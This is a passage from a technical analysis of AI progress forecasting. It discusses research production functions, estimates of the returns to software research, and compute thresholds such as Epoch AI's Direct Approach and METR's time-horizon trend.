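Past progress gives some reason to doubt both extreme forms of complementarity. If raw compute were a hard bottleneck today, it would have been a much tighter one when laboratories had a hundredth as much, and extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing. This objection doesn't apply to the frontier version, because older models were smaller and took less compute to test. But if the number of frontier experiments had stayed constant and labour couldn't replace them, research effort would eventually have stopped growing. Under the Jones law with a positive β, software progress would then have slowed, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as smooth and steady. So either labour can partly replace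 frontier experiments, or researchers have become better at learning from small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive and suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Using AI labour instead of people would make such a trial cheaper. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

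### What laboratories put into research

Cunningham and colleagues cite two sets of estimates, for 2022–2024 and 2023–2025, in which staff numbers at leading laboratories grew 2–3x a year. Both count all employees, so research labour grew more slowly if laboratories hired salespeople faster than researchers. METR assumes that labour doubles each year until 2029, which is at the bottom of this range, and later grows 10% a year, which is far below it.

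*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of the research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai goes to final training runs. For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it uses the spending they disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
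|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

They estimated the compute used for each released model and converted it to dollars using assumed rental prices and chip utilisation rates. The result for MiniMax is especially uncertain because one model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the company's training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

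About 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. This spending covered experiments, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released. Most forecasters treat all of it as experiment compute. Failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

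AI labour became a substantial input to research in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been 1% or less at the start.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

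An hour of agent time does not equal an hour of a researcher's time. When agents successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, people had to step in on more than half of them. Agents also did very little high-level planning. Even if each agent-workday equalled a human one, total labour would have risen only 4.1-fold. With the middle value of METR's labour exponent, that would raise research effort by about 35%.

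OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. AI coding probably contributed, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much labour can achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

### Adding up the inputs by spending

A forecaster can estimate the growth of research effort without knowing the whole production function. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a laboratory spends its money efficiently:

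growth rate of R = sum of (share of spending × growth rate) for each input

An efficient laboratory gets the same extra research from the last dollar it spends on each input, because otherwise it would move money between them. Suppose it spends $30 million on staff and $70 million on compute for experiments. A 1% increase in staff costs $0.3 million and a 1% increase in compute costs $0.7 million, so the extra compute must add 7/3 times as much research as the extra staff. If increasing both by 1% raises R by 1%, staff contribute 0.3% and compute contributes 0.7%. The exponents in a Cobb-Douglas function therefore equal the spending shares, 0.3 and 0.7.

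For example, suppose staff make up 30% of research spending and grow 2.5x a year, experiments make up 60% and grow 3x, and AI inference makes up 10% and grows 10x. Using logarithmic growth rates:

0.3 × 0.916 + 0.6 × 1.099 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.164

Research effort grows about 3.2x a year. AI inference provides a fifth of the growth, although it takes only a tenth of the spending.

Nobody has published all the figures this calculation needs. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion but can't separate out staff costs. An earlier estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models, which is close to the top of METR's range for labour's share.

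Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that staff and experiment compute both grew 3x a year. Research effort then also grew 3x a year, whatever the split between the two. They leave out AI inference because its share was probably small during the period they studied, and they acknowledge that research effort is probably growing much faster now.

Growth in R also equals growth in research spending minus the rise in input prices. According to a projection cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew 1.8x between 2024 and 2025. If computation per dollar improved 1.3x to 1.5x, the amount of compute grew 2.3x to 2.7x. Doing the same calculation for all research spending would require a price index that combines falling compute prices with researchers' wages, and no such index exists.

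The rule works for small changes but can fail badly for large ones. With equal spending shares, it predicts that 100 times as much labour produces 10 times as much research effort. If σ is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, because labour adds less and less as experiments become the bottleneck.

Spending shares can also change quickly, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 of every $1,000 on AI inference, then buys 100 times as much inference while its other inputs and all prices stay the same. The rule gives a 0.5% rise in research effort if it uses the initial share of 0.1%, but 52% if it uses the final share of 9%. Updating the share continuously gives about 10%, which matches the rise in total spending. A forecaster who applies one year's shares to a period of rapid automation could be wrong by a similar margin.

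The rule counts how much inference compute a laboratory uses, but not improvements in the AI systems that run on it. If a better model does twice as much useful work with the same inference compute, research effort rises. Cunningham and colleagues account for this with a separate term for AI capability.

Laboratories may also misjudge how much each input contributes to research, in which case spending shares reflect only what managers believe. When chips are scarce, a laboratory may be unable to buy as many as it wants at the price it pays. An extra dollar of compute would then produce more research than an extra dollar of salaries, so the rule would give too little weight to growth in experiment compute.

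## How large the returns to research have been

The returns to research, r, determine how fast S rises for a given expansion of research. Automated research can keep speeding itself up only if r is above roughly 1. Most central estimates for software lie between 0.8 and 4, while estimates for the whole US economy are around 0.3. The best data come from a chess engine, and those for frontier AI are much poorer.

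### Dividing the growth rates

When S and R both grow steadily, S grows at r times the rate of R, so:

r = growth rate of S ÷ growth rate of R

Cunningham and colleagues apply this ratio to AI laboratories. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. Other growth rates give very different answers:

| Yearly growth in S | r if R grows 2x | r if R grows 3x | r if R grows 4x |
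|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore makes r uncertain too. If effort triples each year, r is 0.43 using the lowest estimate of software growth (1.6x) and 2.1 using Epoch AI's best guess (10x).

The two growth rates must also cover the same activities. The 10x figure includes gains from better training data, which laboratories pay for separately from staff and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found few estimates of what laboratories spend on data. If that spending has grown faster than the rest, dividing the 10x growth in software by growth in staff and experiments alone overstates r.

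The ratio equals λ/β only when the growth rate of S is constant. Taking logarithms of the Jones law and differentiating gives:

proportional change in the growth rate of S = λ × (growth rate of R) − β × (growth rate of S)

If software progress is speeding up, the right side is positive and the ratio understates r. If progress is slowing down, the ratio overstates r.

The chess engine Stockfish shows how large this error can be. Erdil and colleagues report that its efficiency grew 55% a year while research effort grew 23%, a ratio of 2.4. But when they fitted the law to the full series, they found an r of only 0.83 (λ = 0.39, β = 0.48). At those values, the growth rate of efficiency should have been falling by about 17% a year, and its adjustment to the long-run rate has a half-life of nearly eight years. The data cover only 2013 to 2024, so Stockfish's progress probably never settled at that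 rate.

AI laboratories have expanded much faster than chess research, so their progress should settle sooner and the ratio should be less misleading for them. But if reasoning models have sped up software progress, the ratio could now be too low.

### Fitting the law to a series

A researcher with measurements of S and R on many dates can estimate the exponents directly. In logarithms, the law becomes a straight-line equation:

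ln(growth rate of S) = ln δ + λ × ln R − β × ln S

Ordinary regression can then estimate λ and β. The method fails if S ever falls, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. US productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983.

Erdil and colleagues prefer maximum likelihood when they have enough data. They add random variation to the law, then search for the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. When they know only the average growth rate over a long period, they use Bayesian inference. They start with a very wide probability distribution for each parameter and give more weight to values that reproduce the observed growth.

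### The US economy

The best-known estimate of r outside software comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom's team, which covered the US economy and several industries. For the whole economy, S is total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. The team measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men.

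From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom's team assumed λ is 1 and estimated β at about 3.1, so r is about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data with λ free to vary and found an r of about 0.25.

The refit also left the effect of research very uncertain. When Erdil and colleagues repeated the estimate on 100 simulated versions of the series, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. A standard test couldn't rule out that research effort has no effect (p = 0.13). If λ is clearly positive, r is probably close to 0.25, but other evidence is needed to show that λ is positive.

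Computer hardware has had much higher returns. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite Davidson's earlier estimates that r was about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be somewhat too high.

### Chess and other software

Stockfish provides the best software data because its developers measure every improvement. They record gains in Elo, a rating of playing strength, and know how much extra computing time would produce the same gain. Doubling the computing time adds about 99 Elo points. Effort is measured by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers try out proposed changes.

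Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83 from 255 measurements of efficiency, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Unlike in the US data, effort has a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004). But causation could partly run the other way, if people do more testing when the engine is improving quickly. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked for something that changes testing without otherwise affecting progress, but found nothing suitable.

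For four other areas of software, they had only an average rate of progress. They measured effort by counting the authors who published on each subject.

| Field | Measure of effort | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Spending ÷ wages | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.36 (95%, if λ is positive) |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 (95%) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) |
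| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming is a method for allocating limited resources. The high figure for SAT solvers is weakly supported. The researchers derived it by combining a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

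Each of the last four estimates relies on a single growth rate, which is too little data to test whether the law fits the field. The starting assumptions put r between 0.03 and 37 with 90% probability. The data narrowed that range greatly, but different starting assumptions would have given somewhat different results.

Researchers disagree about which field is the best guide to AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to chess because chess has the best data. Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision because it is closer to frontier AI. They also consider algorithms in general, whose median efficiency grew 28% a year on problems with large datasets. They compare this with growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, and put r at about 4, but they stress that this figure is especially unreliable.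 Most programmers don't develop new algorithms, so their numbers are a poor measure of research on algorithms.

The vision estimate also uses a different measure of efficiency from the reinforcement learning estimate. The first is based on the compute needed for training, and the second on the amount of experience a system needs to learn. Epoch AI points out that neither shows how much more research AI systems could do on a given set of chips, which is what matters once AI does the research.

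### Why the data can't separate λ from β

From a period of steady growth, we can estimate r but not λ and β separately. More years of steady growth wouldn't help, because ln S and ln R would both keep rising linearly over time.

Real series aren't perfectly smooth, but they can come close. In the US data, the correlation between productivity and research effort is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb that multiplies the sample size by one minus the square of the correlation:

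67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

The 67 years of data therefore help separate the exponents only about as much as three independent observations would. As a result, the standard errors are large, at 0.8 for λ and 2.5 for β. For computer vision, the 90% intervals run from 0.3 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.2 to 4.1 for β. The Stockfish data give much tighter estimates of both because the number of tests rose and fell while efficiency kept improving.

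Exponents from earlier economic studies also vary widely. An appendix to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research labour, which corresponds to λ, and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on existing knowledge, which corresponds to 1 − β. At the top of the second range, β is negative, so discoveries would make later ones easier overall. Three analyses by Porter and Stern of the same group of rich countries cover most of that range, so the estimates evidently depend heavily on the choice of statistical model.

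Forecasters therefore choose λ mainly by judgement. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. A better estimate would require frequent measurements of software efficiency during an abrupt change in research effort. The surge in AI research labour during 2026 could be such a change, but public estimates of training compute since 2024 are too uncertain to show how S responded.

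### What a headcount leaves out

Counts of authors or staff omit the compute used for experiments. If that compute has grown faster than the number of researchers, total research effort has also grown faster than headcount, and estimates of r based on headcount are too high.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 that show the size of this bias. They use logarithmic growth rates of 1.3 for compute (3.7x a year) and 0.85 for staff (2.3x), and 1.1 for software efficiency (3x). They give compute a weight of 0.67, the middle of their estimates of its share of research spending. Research effort then grows at:

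0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

This gives r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96. With staff as the only input, r would be 1.29, and with compute as the only input, it would be 0.85. The exact spending shares matter little, because r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across the range of compute shares that Ho and Whitfill consider. The assumed growth of S matters much more, because r would be 2.0 if S grew 10x a year.

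Leaving out research done elsewhere has the opposite effect. OpenAI uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the growth of total effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that outside discoveries may be less useful because academics can't test them at the scale of frontier models. They also estimated r for language models by counting published papers, and got a central value above those for computer vision and reinforcement learning. That count misses work in neighbouring fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and drew heavily on computer vision research.

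An r that includes compute is the right value when staff and compute grow together. If AI supplied ever more research labour while experiment compute stayed fixed, the gains would be smaller. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the returns to labour alone are:

returns to labour alone = (1 − γ) × r

Here γ is the weight on compute. If γ is two-thirds, an r of 0.96 becomes 0.32. Ho and Whitfill find that this adjustment brings all their estimates below 1, including the higher ones based on papers.

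The adjustment is only as reliable as the production function it assumes, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates leave open whether extra labour would contribute more than Cobb-Douglas implies or soon achieve almost nothing.

### How 1.4 becomes 1.2

Davidson and Houlden, like Eth and Davidson, try to estimate the returns that would apply if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson start from the estimates for vision and other software. They think r could be up to twice as high after counting techniques such as fine-tuning and faster ways of running models, whose gains multiply those from better training. Counting improvements in AI's capabilities as well as its efficiency could double r again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4, which they reduce to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

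Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time:

| Step | Change | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, efficiency gained per doubling of researchers | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't move to larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
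| Returns worsen by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment changes what S measures. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. A training method that halves the compute needed also lets a developer train a more capable model with the original compute budget, and each copy of that model does better research. They assume that doubling training efficiency is worth 2 doublings of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

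Ho and Whitfill are less sure that including intelligence raises r. Smarter researchers may be worth far more than additional ones, which would raise r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than effective compute, in which case measuring output by intelligence would lower r.

The 1.45 for post-training is a judgement. It allows for techniques that make AI think faster, but also for the possibility that such techniques soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

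The cut from 4 to 3 to account for experiment compute matters most, and it is hard to reconcile with a simple production function. Davidson and Houlden give labour and compute equal weight. If both had grown at the same rate in the past, compute would have produced half of the measured progress, so the estimate should fall from 4 to 2. With the later adjustments unchanged, the final figure would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

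They make a smaller cut because the most useful experiments may be those close in size to the largest training runs. Laboratories can't run many more of these than before, because the largest runs have grown along with the supply of compute. If the number of such experiments hasn't grown at all, past progress came from labour, and no cut is needed. The cut to 3 is a compromise between no cut and the larger one.

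Eth and Davidson give further reasons to expect a modest effect. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them, and stop them as soon as the result is clear. These methods could plausibly save compute, but nobody has measured how much they would save in a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing.

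The next adjustment is for hardware size. When researchers get larger computers, they can discover methods that work only at the new scale, and the easiest of these may account for much of past progress. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden multiply their estimate by the ratio of the two, 9/16. The two studies also differ in method and period, so the ratio may reflect more than the effect of scale.

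The last adjustment assumes that returns, r, fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If those limits are ten orders of magnitude away, which is mostly a guess, r falls by 0.17 for each tenfold improvement in software. About three such improvements are expected by 2030.

Davidson and Houlden then set the range from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives a 58% chance that the value is above 1. If the median were 0.8 and the range were set the same way, the chance would be 40%.

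Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 isn't directly comparable with the other estimates of r. It describes returns to labour alone, so dividing by labour's weight of 0.5 gives 2.4 for labour and compute together. It also counts copies of AI instead of training efficiency. Dividing by 2 to correct for that brings the figure back to 1.2, fairly close to the 1.0 of Cunningham and colleagues and the 0.96 of Ho and Whitfill. The gap is larger when only labour grows, with 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden and 0.32 from Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures. A forecaster who uses effective compute, C × S, needs a value of r that describes training efficiency, so a figure that counts copies would need converting first.

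### Evidence that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what existing data can show, and they recommend experiments. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much a shortage of compute slows research. Other experiments could train models with old and new algorithms on the same data, to separate progress in algorithms from progress in data. Experiments could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers need fewer large experiments.

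The last kind is the hardest to carry out, because a test at frontier scale needs as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill also caution that the model could be flawed even if the measurements are good. Economists developed the Jones law for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, but automation could increase research labour by orders of magnitude in a few years.

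Laboratories could improve the estimates sooner by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would make estimates of the growth of S more accurate. They also ask for two kinds of data to measure the growth of R. These are yearly spending on experiments and on AI that does research, and staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. They also suggest that laboratories calculate their own price index for research.

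## From effective compute to a forecast date

To turn a path for effective compute, E, into a date, a modeller needs a threshold, meaning the amount of E at which the target event happens. If E grows at a steady rate, the wait is:

years to the threshold = ln(threshold ÷ current E) ÷ growth rate of E

Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. If S had tripled every year since mid-2020, that run was equivalent to 243 times as much compute with 2020 algorithms, or 1.2×10^29 FLOP. A threshold of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is about 8 million times higher. If E grows 12x a year, it reaches the threshold in 6.4 years, at the end of 2031. If S had instead grown 10x a year and continued at that rate, E would reach the threshold in early 2028. The growth rate of S affects both how much E has already grown and how fast it will grow from here.

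An error in the threshold matters less when E grows quickly. Each order of magnitude of error shifts the forecast date by 11 months if E grows 12x a year, but by 22 months if it grows at the 3.6x a year that Cotra and Davidson originally expected.

### Thresholds based on the brain

The oldest method compares computers with the human brain. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their forecasts on how many operations the brain performs per second. In 1988, Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

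Operations per second describe how much compute it takes to run a mind, but a developer also has to train one, so Cotra estimated training compute. Her preferred medians range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. If effective compute (E) grew 12x a year, it would take six and a half years to cross that range.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's median estimate is that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This means that if experts in 2020 had been given that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it, they could have designed a training run that produced AGI. He estimates that AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 FLOP, four orders of magnitude less, though he finds any gap from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

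The two thresholds constrain each other. Existing AI can't yet perform 20% of tasks, so if AGI needs only 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run, the gap between the thresholds must be smaller than 1,000-fold. Davidson's simulations discard combinations that break this rule, which lowers the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Full automation also requires enough chips to run the trained system in place of every worker, so a developer can pass the training threshold and still have to wait for hardware.

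GATE derives its requirement using the same method and gives AGI in 2034 with its median settings. Nobody can verify any of these thresholds before AGI arrives. A large training run that fails to produce AGI rules out the lowest values, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the true figure is 10^32 or 10^36.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses human writing as its benchmark instead of the brain. Language models learn by imitating text, and models trained with more compute imitate it better. If a model could write scientific papers that an expert couldn't tell from real ones, it could probably do much of the underlying work. The Direct Approach estimates how much compute a developer would need to train such a model.

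It starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, with N for parameters and D for training text:

loss = L₀ + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The loss above the floor L₀ corresponds to how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. As that excess shrinks, the judge has to read more before deciding. In an internal poll, Epoch AI's researchers guessed that AI becomes transformative when a human judge needs between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens to decide (80% interval). A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. The researchers also guessed that a human judge needs about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge.

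The middle of the interval is about 21,000 tokens for a human, or 400 for an ideal judge. If the ideal judge decides once the odds reach 10 to 1, the excess loss must be ln 10 ÷ 400, or about 0.006 per token. Under the scaling law, reaching that loss requires a training run of about 10^34 FLOP, given the best split between model size and training text.

Epoch AI treats such a figure as a soft upper bound, because developers may find ways to automate reasoning that need less compute than imitating people word by word. It therefore moves every requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which turns 10^34 into roughly 3×10^31. It also gives less weight to requirements near 10^25 FLOP, since runs of that size had not produced transformative AI.

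The scaling law makes the method look more precise than it is, and the threshold depends on opinion almost as much as Davidson's does. Excess loss falls so slowly with compute that a model needs about 3 million times the compute to make the judge read ten times as much. The poll's interval for the number of tokens therefore covers about 13 orders of magnitude in compute, and the guess about human judges adds more uncertainty.

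In each simulation, transformative AI arrives in the first year when software efficiency × investment × FLOP per dollar exceeds the requirement. The median arrival year is 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Some dates are late because spending on a training run levels off at a small share of world output, and software gains also have a limit. If a simulation hasn't met the requirement by then, arrival may take decades more, and 9% of simulations don't meet it this century.

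### Time horizon as a yardstick

The AI Futures Project argues that benchmark results now provide better evidence about the threshold than comparisons with the brain. Its preferred benchmark is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds, and the longest take many hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and AI agents tried each task about eight times.

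For each AI system, the researchers fitted this curve:

probability of success = σ(b × (ln H − ln t))

Here t is the time a person takes, H is the time horizon, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and b describes how sharply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals H, the probability of success is 50%. The horizon for 80% success on the same curve is four to six times shorter.

A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeds at roughly a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them, and agents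 usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than the horizon of any single model, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

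They chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone because new employees often become useful after about that long. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, which would take 3.7 years at the historical rate. Their central date is slightly later, in mid-2029, because o3 was ahead of the trend. If the faster growth of 2024–2025 continued, the date would be around 2027.

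A coupled model needs this milestone in effective compute instead of years. In the data of Whitfill and colleagues, 1% more compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%, so a 91-fold longer horizon takes roughly 20,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 12x a year, that takes four years, close to the result from the calendar trend. Unlike the calendar trend, the compute version can also show what happens if C or S starts growing at a different rate.

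The AI Futures Project guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, then sets its requirement for one in this way. The horizon is hard to guess, partly because people take such different amounts of time to do the same task. When METR tested agents on its own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents performed about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. A forecaster predicting when AI could replace experienced staff might therefore need a horizon 5 to 18 times longer on METR's scale. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that adds 16 to 29 months to the forecast.

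### Faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which means its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never produces an infinite horizon, so the project concludes that the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, even without help from automated research. Its model includes this by letting each doubling be easier than the last.

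Suppose the next doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is:

7 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 months

As n increases, this approaches 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in just under six years. Starting from two hours:

| Horizon to reach | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 6.4 | 45 months | 34 months |
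| One year (2,000 hours) | 10.0 | 70 months | 46 months |
| 100 years (200,000 hours) | 16.6 | 116 months | 58 months |

Assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last brings the one-month milestone forward by less than a year and the longest one by almost five years. The choice of threshold also matters less, because moving from a one-year to a 100-year requirement adds only 12 months to the forecast, compared with 46 months when doubling times are constant. In a coupled model, the same arithmetic applies to the effective compute that each doubling requires.

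The historical data don't show this pattern clearly. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But a curve whose doubling time shrinks slowly looks almost exponential at first, so this comparison can't rule out a mild version of the pattern.

*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis of METR's updated data, finds that growth later sped up, with horizons growing about 10x a year recently, compared with about 3x before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used little of their compute, and the analysis predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizable share. Faster growth caused by a temporary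 increase in one type of training would not mean that long tasks are becoming inherently easier.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from using human time to measure task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then increases steadily with each further doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models' time horizons passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024. If difficulty keeps rising steadily on longer tasks, that is evidence against the idea that later doublings get easier.

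### Where measurement stands in late 2026

METR's original tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR can't find the limit of a model's ability without tasks that the model fails. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

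The trend has also been a poor guide to the short term. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a March 2026 essay by a METR employee, says the long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The employee's own forecasts from a month earlier already seemed too conservative.

METR's newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but that the models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on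 coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Independent checks support the growth rate more than the levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift a forecast by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the long-run rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the doubling time could be wrong too, but the public data can't show whether it did.

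Time horizons on real research work are far shorter than 16 hours. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. A logistic curve through each pair of points puts the 50% horizon at about two hours in October, up from about 50 minutes in March. Still, the implied doubling time of about five months is no slower than METR's long-run trend.

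The same curves suggest that the 80% horizon barely rose, from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and this result extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. But the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a similar result in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Forecasters can still use METR's trend to compare models, but treating a one-month METR horizon as a month of real research would put the date too early, probably by at least a year or two.

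### Why horizon growth follows compute growth

The slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues needs few assumptions about the threshold itself. Write H for the time horizon, C for training compute and K for experiment compute. The horizon depends on effective compute through some smooth function F:

H = F(S × C)

Software efficiency follows the Jones law, with K as the only research input.

The derivation begins by taking the growth rate of the equation for H. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. Then:

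growth of H = ε × (growth of C + growth of S)

The long-run rule for the Jones law adds:

growth of S = r × growth of K

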